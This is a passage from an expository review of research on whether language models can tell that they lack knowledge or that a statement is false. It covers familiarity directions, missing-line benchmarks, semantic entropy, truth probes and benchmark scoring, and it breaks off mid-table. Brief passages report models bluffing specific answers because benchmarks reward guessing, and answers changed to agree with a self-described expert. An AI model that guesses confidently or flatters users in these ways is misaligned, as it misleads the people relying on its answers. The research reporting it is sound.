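In the smaller model, adding the unknown direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% on questions about unknown entities of every type. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown after the model had declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

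These additions were about twice as long as the hidden state. Adding so much shows that the unknown direction can cause a refusal, but not that it normally does. Removing the direction is a better test of its normal role. When the researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write along it, refusals fell sharply.

The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads in later layers copy facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known names.

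The model's written statements about its own knowledge are less reliable. Asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little. A developer who asks a model whether it recognises a name may therefore get a less accurate answer than one read from its hidden states.

### A refusal that familiarity switches off

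In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced parts of the network with features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features strengthened or weakened one another, and checked the results by switching features on and off in the original model.

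"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a question from a user activates "can't answer" features by default, and that other features suppress them if the question contains a familiar name. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

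The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but knows little about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper of his. Similarly, a model may be familiar with Marie Curie but not know her landlord's name.

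If this account is right, some hallucinations occur even though the model has a detector for missing facts, because the detector responds to how familiar a person is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has a particular fact about them. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, though, and the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The default refusal also comes from post-training, so a base model may recognise that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer.

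### Reading familiarity before the answer begins

Finding a single direction takes a trained autoencoder and a search through thousands of candidates. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used a much cruder measure, the spread of activity across a whole layer. He tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He collected 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Each prompt asked in Polish for one sentence on who or what the name referred to. He measured the spread at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

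If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in a layer's feed-forward network, its share of the activity is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and Brzezinka measured the concentration of these shares in two ways:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The inverse of the inverse participation ratio (IPR), 1/IPR, is roughly the number of neurons that account for most of the activity. If four neurons have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the activity, the IPR is 0.52 and 1/IPR is 1.9. If each has a share of 0.25, 1/IPR is 4. The second measure, entropy, is low when the activity is concentrated and high when it is spread out. The idea was that recalling facts about a familiar name would concentrate the activity in fewer neurons.

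Brzezinka also trained an ordinary probe on the hidden states for comparison. These are the AUROC scores across the four models:

| Comparison | Spread of activity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented names, all categories | 0.95–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure real athletes | 0.97–1.00 | Almost exactly 1.00 |
| Obscure real and invented athletes | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

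The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is the best evidence that the signal tracks familiarity. All those names are real, so odd spellings in the invented names cannot explain the result.

Obscure and invented names are much harder to tell apart. Brzezinka reported the best result over many layers and both measures, which inflates the scores. When he randomly shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes, the best result still exceeded 0.70 to 0.72 in one shuffle in 20. The comparison between obscure and invented athletes has the same number of names, so the lowest score, the smallest model's 0.70, could be due to chance. The higher scores probably aren't, but they could come from the way the invented names are formed.

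Despite the strong signal for famous names, the models almost never declined to answer. Brzezinka collected five answers per athlete from each model, 2,520 in all. Of these, 1,680 were about obscure or invented people. The full set included two refusals and one hedged answer.

The request for a single sentence may have discouraged refusals but did not prevent them. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, refused in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference between Gemma and Bielik therefore probably comes from post-training. Gemma also refused slightly more often for obscure real athletes than for invented ones, as one would expect if refusals depend on whether the athlete is unfamiliar to the model and not on whether the athlete exists.

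Recognising a name is also much easier than knowing facts about the person. The smallest Bielik model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under a strict judge it did not give five correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous ones. The largest model did for 19. The signal mostly indicates whether the model has encountered the name, not whether its answer is true.

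### Degrees of familiarity

Famous and invented names are the easiest to tell apart. For a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish entities, divided into ten equal bands by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. He trained a probe on twelve models to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names. He then checked whether its score also rose with page views among the real entities, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

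| Family | Training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Existing models with further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Size mattered less than exposure to Polish. The correlation for Qwen3 was 0.08 with 1.7 billion parameters and only 0.11 with 14 billion. Two PLLuM models began as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, and further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other.

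So the hidden states contain graded information about how well the training text covered a name, at least in models trained on enough text about such names. Merullo and colleagues needed the correct answer to estimate frequencies from a model, but this score can be computed from the question alone, so a system could use it to decide whether to answer or to look something up.

On a held-out test set, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each family. Spelling could explain much of this, because a classifier that used only short letter sequences in the names, without a language model, reached 0.79. The real names also included famous ones, which makes the task easier than telling an obscure person from an invented one.

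Three of the four models in that test never refused in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, refused in 44% of its answers about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones. For real people, its refusal rate was 52% to 64%, depending on their profession, but for real cities it was only 3%. Its refusals therefore seem to reflect caution about biographies as well as a lack of facts.

To test whether familiarity can control refusals, Brzezinka returned to the 126 athletes of his earlier study. He subtracted the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, which gave a familiarity direction $d$ of length 1. While Gemma-4-12B wrote its answers, he changed the hidden states in one middle layer:

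$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{rms}(h) \cdot d$$

The factor rms(h) is the typical size of an entry in the hidden state, so $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push relative to that size.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 100%, pushed towards "unfamiliar" (α = −24) |
| Obscure real | 81% | 0%, pushed towards "familiar" (α = +8) |
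| Invented | 64% | 0%, pushed towards "familiar" (α = +8) |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal and often produced gibberish, so the effect depends on the direction of the push.

This experiment covers one model and one category of names, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes he used to find it. Because he also changed the hidden states at every token of the answer, the experiment does not show that the model's ordinary processing of a name leads it to refuse. The weight edits by Ferrando and colleagues are better evidence for that, although in a different model.

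Both of Brzezinka's studies use Polish names, and each contrast in the earlier one uses 84 names. Asking the question in English instead of Polish barely weakened the signal when the names stayed the same. For names that the probe had not seen in training, Bielik kept almost all of its AUROC after the switch, but Gemma kept only 74% to 93%. A probe fitted to one set of names and questions may therefore work less well on others.

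Even with these limits, the fifth premise is wrong about unfamiliar names. In several model families, an internal signal marks a name as unfamiliar before the model answers. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 still readily invent biographies, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would predict, but they do so because their post-training never connected this signal to a refusal, not because the signal is missing.

### A line missing from a poem

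Familiarity doesn't help a model detect what is missing from a text in its prompt. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub.

The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines two shares: how many of the listed lines are really missing, and how many of the missing lines are on the list. If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60 and the F1 is 0.67, or 67%. These are some of the scores from 2025:

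| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% |

Models did far better at finding additions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. That comparison exaggerates the difference between additions and omissions, because a line from Harry Potter would stand out in a poem or a program even without the original beside it.

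Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism. Every key belongs to a token that is present, so a missing line has no key to attend to. They tested this by putting the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had removed something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

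The improvement from marking each gap fits the explanation that attention has no keys for missing items, but it would fit almost any other explanation too, because the markers show the model where to look, which is most of the task. *AbsenceBench* also includes no model without attention, and all the models it tested found gaps much more easily in some kinds of document than in others. The best models found nearly all the missing items in number sequences, even though attention has no keys for those either.

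The missing line does have keys in the original. The difficulty may come from the order of processing. A transformer processes the original first, and tokens there cannot attend to the copy that follows, so the model can detect that a line has no counterpart only while it processes the copy or writes its answer. There can still be evidence of a gap at that stage. When the copy jumps from line 3 to line 5, attention can match line 5 with the original, where line 4 comes before it. Placing the task description after both documents, too late to affect how the model processed them, also lowered Claude's score on a set of poems from 78.8% to 66.1%.

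Omissions cause similar trouble when a model judges someone else's text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI judges of clinical notes, which can quote a wrong dose but have nothing to quote when a note leaves out an allergy. The paper accepts the attention account but points out that markers can't help here, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing. An automated search for a better prompt found a more practical solution, in which the judge goes through a list of items. The judge then answers questions such as "Does the note mention allergies?" instead of "Did the note leave anything out?"

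The 2025 scores are a poor guide to what a current system can do, because a model that can write and run code can use a short program to compare two documents line by line. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores from May 2026 for a pipeline that appears to do this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model older than most of those in the original test. The pipeline scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 44.7% on code changes.

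### From unfamiliar to non-existent

A program can find a line missing from a copy of a poem because the original contains every line that should be there. Nobody has a complete list of everything that exists. A model that does not recognise a name can compare it only with what it learned from its corpus, which leaves out most people, villages and school concerts.

What an unfamiliar name reveals therefore depends on how completely the corpus covers things of that kind. Let $r$ be the share of names in users' questions that refer to nothing, and let $m$ be the chance that a real thing of the same kind is unfamiliar to the model. If invented names are always unfamiliar, then

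$$\Pr(\text{does not exist} \mid \text{unfamiliar}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,m}$$

Suppose that one name in ten is invented. With made-up but plausible values of $m$, the results are very different:

| Kind of thing | Chance that a real one is unfamiliar | Chance that an unfamiliar one does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| Village | 0.1 | 53% |
| Private person | 0.99 | 10% |

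If a model could perfectly detect unfamiliar names, it could safely reply that a country's supposed capital does not exist when it didn't recognize the name. But it could say only that it has no information about an unfamiliar private person, because what people have written down limits what it can infer from not recognizing a name.

Models treat rare and invented things alike. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 names and technical terms, such as "pericline circuit" and "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never occur in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. Across eight models and several types of question, the rate at which models abstained on invented items correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare real ones, but only at 0.32 with the rate on common ones.

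The way a question is put makes a large difference. These are the shares of replies about invented terms in which the model did not abstain:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely accepted an invented term when asked whether it existed, but explained more than a third of them when the question assumed they existed. In many of these cases, the model evidently had the information it needed to doubt the term, but the wording of the question kept that information from affecting the answer. The Galileo prompt worked similarly, by presenting a falsehood as settled. Larger models were also not always more cautious. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms,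 about twice as many as the 8B version.

The percentages overstate how serious some of these failures are. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug has made a sensible inference. The benchmark counts that as a hallucination unless the model indicates that it is guessing. Abstaining can also look better than it is. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that did abstain and found that 17% contained a false claim about something related.

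Familiar things that do not exist cause the opposite problem. Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, appears in a great deal of text, so a familiarity signal would not stop a model from answering a question about its population. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 models with statements about places from fiction and places the researchers had invented. They put 100 such statements in front of a question about a real city. The typical model then stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before when the added statements were about invented cities, and about a quarter when they were about fictional ones. This suggests that models process unreal places differently depending on how familiar the places are, though the experiment does not test whether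 models can tell that a place is unreal.

For familiar subjects, a model has to use what it has learned about them to infer that something is missing. For example, it needs the fact that π's digits never end to reply that π has no last digit. To reject the story that Aristotle learned from Galileo, it needs to use when both men lived, because a detector for unfamiliar names would not respond to either one.

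## Whether a model can tell that a statement is false

A familiarity signal can flag a question about an invented athlete, but not a wrong answer about Barack Obama, because the model has plenty of information about him. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", it does so because his name often appears near "Chicago" in its training text. To catch the error, the network would need some internal signal that differs between correct and wrong answers about Obama.

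### Errors about familiar people

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a subject, not whether the answer is true. They tested the base models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 queries drawn from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's output distribution changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before and after. This divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. It has the same formula as the extra loss of a model that cannot distinguish two equally likely states of the world.

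Suppose there are only two possible cities. If blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking an unknown woman's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.06 to 0.05, the divergence is about 0.0002, so her name has almost no influence on the answer. Cheang and colleagues call an error an associated hallucination if its divergence is higher than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

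They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and also tried two simpler signals. These are the AUROC scores:

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
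| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The hidden states suggest why. In a late layer of Llama, the last-token states for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did those for different associated errors. For unassociated errors it was about 0.5, probably because a state with little information about the person mostly reflects the wording of the question. The researchers acknowledge that some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers follows from how they sorted them. But corrupting the hidden states of the name or the last token also affected both groups alike, and neither was used in the sorting.

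Associated errors are more common for well-known people. For about the least popular third of the subjects Llama was asked about, judged by Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. A perfect detector of unassociated errors would still be very useful. If the model declined to answer whenever the detector flagged an error, its accuracy on the questions it did answer about the most popular people would rise from 52% to 79%. The other 21% of those answers would be associated errors, which the detector would not flag.

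Training a model to refuse questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about as often as it refused questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

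The boundary between the two groups is somewhat arbitrary. An error counts as unassociated if it depends on the name even slightly less than the average correct answer does, although many correct answers fall below that average too. The experiments also cover only two fairly small models and short completions about people.

People easily make associated errors too, as the paper's example shows. It contrasts the false claim about Obama's birthplace with the statement that he studied in Chicago, which it presents as true. Obama taught law in Chicago but earned his degrees in New York and Massachusetts.

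### Attention to the subject

Earlier work had found attention to be a good guide to accuracy. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. A request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award has two constraints, for example. Their detector, SAT Probe, estimates the probability that an answer satisfies a constraint as

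$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot A + b)}}$$

where $A$ lists the attention weights on the constraint's tokens across all layers and heads, and training on labelled answers sets $w$ and $b$. For several constraints it multiplies the probabilities, so 0.9 for the director and 0.6 for the award give 0.54 for the whole answer.

On more than 40,000 prompts, SAT Probe predicted errors by Llama 2 models about as well as the models' own probabilities did, and combining the two usually worked best. When the researchers asked Llama 2 70B for basketball players' birth years, it answered correctly for 31% of players in the fifth whose names received the least attention from the model, and for 91% in the fifth whose names received the most.

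This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues better than it seems to. Attention to a player's name also predicted the player's popularity, and errors about obscure players are mostly unassociated, the kind that can be detected well from attention. But even among the fifth of Llama 2 13B's answers with the strongest attention, about 35% were wrong, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that attention doesn't explain every failure.

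### Asking the same question several times

A detector can also ignore the network's internals and check whether repeated answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model decides. If $P(c)$ is the probability of the group of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

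$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

A simple version of the method uses the share of sampled answers in each group as $P(c)$. Here are three invented cases with five samples each:

| Question | Sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's birthplace, from a model that gets it right | "Honolulu", "In Honolulu", "It was Honolulu", "He was born in Honolulu", "Honolulu is his birthplace" | 5 | 0 |
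| Obama's birthplace, from a model that gets it wrong | "Chicago", "In Chicago", "It was Chicago", "He was born in Chicago", "Chicago is his birthplace" | 5 | 0 |
| Birthplace of a village footballer | "Leeds", "In Leeds", "Hull", "York", "Bradford" | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |

For the footballer, the sum is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log 0.2), or 1.33. If every wording counted as a separate answer, all three cases would score log 5, or 1.61, and the measure would not distinguish them. Grouping by meaning correctly singles out the footballer, but it gives "Chicago" the same score as "Honolulu" because the model's answer has the same meaning every time in both cases.

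Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.69, as did a probe on the final hidden state. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong and arbitrary answers, which change with the random numbers used for sampling. They say it doesn't cover errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. It can also raise false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

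*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model makes consistently. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

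Scores near or below chance are expected. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, it can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. The expected score is therefore half the share of correct answers that are unanimous, or 0.45 if 90% of them are. Scores slightly above 0.5 probably reflect differences between samples or mistakes in grouping them.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their errors.

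Tan and colleagues define self-consistent errors by repetition, while Cheang and colleagues define associated errors by dependence on the name, but the two categories probably overlap a good deal. A similar consistency test by Cheang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama's unassociated errors and 0.62 on its associated ones.

### Reading truth from hidden states

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from the hidden states of a language model processing them. It did much better than methods based on the sentences' probabilities. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so that one direction in the hidden states separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such a direction could arise because it helps a model predict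 text in which false statements cluster.

Negation is a good test of what a probe has learned. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines this failure across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer onward, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of that form. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was close to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every true one below the false ones.

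A probe that responded to whether a city and a country go together would behave this way. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia don't go together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated sentences, so the network had combined the association with the word "not" by that point. This is good evidence that hidden states in the right layer can encode more than association. Poulis and colleagues also found that a truth direction appeared in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check.

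Judging a supplied sentence is different from detecting an error in one's own answer. A supplied sentence such as "Paris is in Australia" contradicts an association the model has learned, whereas a model's own error, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", may come from one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed models' own answers and found that how well errors can be detected depends on which token is probed. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". For trivia answers by Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe at the equivalent token had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the whole answer.

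Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. On questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The hidden states therefore contained information about which answer was right, and the model's usual way of choosing an answer did not use it.

But their probes transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained on one of their ten datasets often beat chance on another, but rarely beat a simple measure based on token probabilities. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several separate encodings of truth instead of a universal one.

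*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both general and specific truth directions exist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement can easily miss the general one. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. These probes mostly failed on answers the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. But a probe trained on all the datasets together, including those answers, did well on every one.

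The general direction may have little effect in practice. When Ying and colleagues pushed the hidden states along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Pushing along the general direction made the model slightly worse at this. Post-training also affects detection. A probe trained on several kinds of fact detected answers changed to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

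Two comparisons support probes in general but cast doubt on many specific methods. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compared 16 detectors and found that methods using internal states could reach the highest scores, but that results varied a lot between tasks and models. Models' statements about their own confidence were a poor guide to truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that Azaria and Mitchell's method averaged 0.878 across twelve models on HaluBench, a benchmark of answers to questions about supplied passages. A newer method, DRIFT, did equally well, but five others were close to chance. These high scores are weak evidence that a method can detect errors of memory, because a detector on HaluBench can compare the answer with the passage. On TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage, DRIFT scored 0.729.

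Tan and colleagues provide the best evidence that probes can also detect errors about familiar things. Their probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors, where semantic entropy failed, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. These scores are lower than the probes' scores on other errors, but higher than those Cheang and colleagues report for associated errors. One possible reason they are higher is that Tan and colleagues' probes read the hidden states after the model had written its answer, while Cheang and colleagues' probes appear to read them before. At the end of the question, "Chicago" is only one possible continuation, and the hidden state may contain little about whether that answer is right.

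Cheang and colleagues are right that hidden states contain much weaker information about truth when the model is recalling something. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would miss many errors or reject many correct answers. But they overstate their case if they mean that hidden states contain no information about truth beyond recall.

A second model can help because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues gave the answer to another model and combined probes on both models, the probes' scores on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. This approach works less well if both models learned the same popular myth.

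A model can also check a statement by writing out what it has learned about the subject. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo change one detail in each of 26,803 true sentences, for example by making a Scottish musician Irish, and then asked it whether each sentence contained misinformation. It detected 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it first worked through the sentence step by step. The model often had the right fact and only needed to retrieve it. Detection was better when the facts were well known. This doesn't contradict the finding that associated errors are common for popular people, because the researchers had asked the model to produce these falsehoods.

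### Learning about falsehoods from true statements

Nearly all of these probes were trained on examples labelled as true or false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could work without labels. In their setting, a world is a set $K$ of true statements, and the detector has a list of all possible worlds. It receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, and every one of them eventually appears. It can also check whether any statement is in $G$, the set of statements that a language model can produce. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, which means that $G$ contains something outside $K$. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, with no limit on how long that takes.

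They prove that such a detector exists if and only if true statements alone are enough to work out which world is the actual one. This is a classic problem in learning theory, and it has no solution for most collections of worlds.

Suppose, for example, that either every lottery ticket number is valid or only the numbers from 1 to some unknown limit are, and that the model can produce every number. The detector sees only valid tickets, which may repeat. If it sees ticket 1 again and again, it must at some point guess that the model hallucinates, since 1 may be the only valid number. Ticket 2 then repeats until the detector makes the same guess, then ticket 3, and so on forever. Every number eventually appears, so every number is valid and the model never hallucinates, even though the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does.

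(The illustration that Karbasi and colleagues themselves give doesn't work. They say that detection is impossible when the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number. But the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number, and a detector can check the model's output against it. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.)

Detection is always possible when the detector is also given labelled errors. It is given a list that eventually includes every statement, each labelled true or false, and it checks whether the model can produce any of the false ones. Any falsehood the model can produce is therefore found eventually. The proof gives no limit on how many labels this takes, and its detector only looks statements up, whereas a useful detector has to recognise falsehoods that nobody has labelled.

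The theorem applies to next-token training because a corpus mostly contains what people wrote, without marking which other statements would be false. It holds for detectors of any design or computing power, so the difficulty is not specific to transformers. However, the theorem concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false.

Real text also contains more information about falsehoods than text in the theorem's worst cases does. If the true statements included "it is false that $x$" for every false $x$, they would be as informative as labels. Some web pages include such statements about popular myths. Other facts rule out alternatives implicitly. Anyone who knows that a person has only one birthplace can reject Chicago after reading that someone was born in Honolulu. If the corpus never gives a person's birthplace, it provides no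 comparable way to rule out a wrong city.

Post-training can supply labelled errors through rejected answers and failed checks, and Karbasi and colleagues see their result as explaining why human feedback has been so useful. But labels don't make every error easy to detect. Cheang and colleagues gave their probes 1,000 labelled associated errors and 1,000 correct answers, and the best probe still misranked about three in ten pairs of one error and one correct answer.

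## Whether a model can learn to say "I don't know"

Labelled errors can also teach a model when to withhold an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard "I don't know" as just one more learned continuation, but a learned continuation is still informative if it becomes likely in the right circumstances. "Canberra" is also a learned continuation, and it is the right answer when someone asks for the capital of Australia.

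### What the phrase responds to

Imagine two models that both decline to give a village footballer's birthday. One has learned to decline whenever someone asks for a stranger's date of birth. The other declines when its own answer would probably be wrong. A single reply looks the same from both, but some tests would separate them:

| Test | If surface cues trigger the phrase | If missing knowledge triggers it |
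|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer the questions it declined | It is right about as often as on the others | It is mostly wrong |
| Ask two questions with the same wording, one about a fact it has learned | It treats both alike | It declines only the other one |
| Teach it the missing fact and ask again | It still declines | It answers |
| Announce a higher penalty for errors | Nothing systematic changes | It declines more, starting with its shakiest answers |

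The first test is the easiest to run, but a model could partly pass it on surface cues alone, because questions that contain unusual names or ask for exact dates are often about facts it lacks. Real models probably use both surface cues and some internal signal of whether they have the fact. Gemma-4-12B refused to describe real people far more often than real cities, which looks like a response to the topic. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the refusal features responded to whether the name was familiar when the rest of the question stayed the same.

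### Why guessing wins on most tests

Even if models can learn to abstain, they often guess. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. On such a benchmark, a model that guesses 365 birthdays it has never seen should score about one point and produce 364 false dates, while a model that abstains scores zero. They compare this to students bluffing in exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest student might write "sometime in autumn".

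"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Under WildBench's grading instructions, though, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. That doesn't measure hallucination, since a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence and have no calibration error.

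Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a change that replaces guesses with admissions of ignorance can look like a step backwards. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
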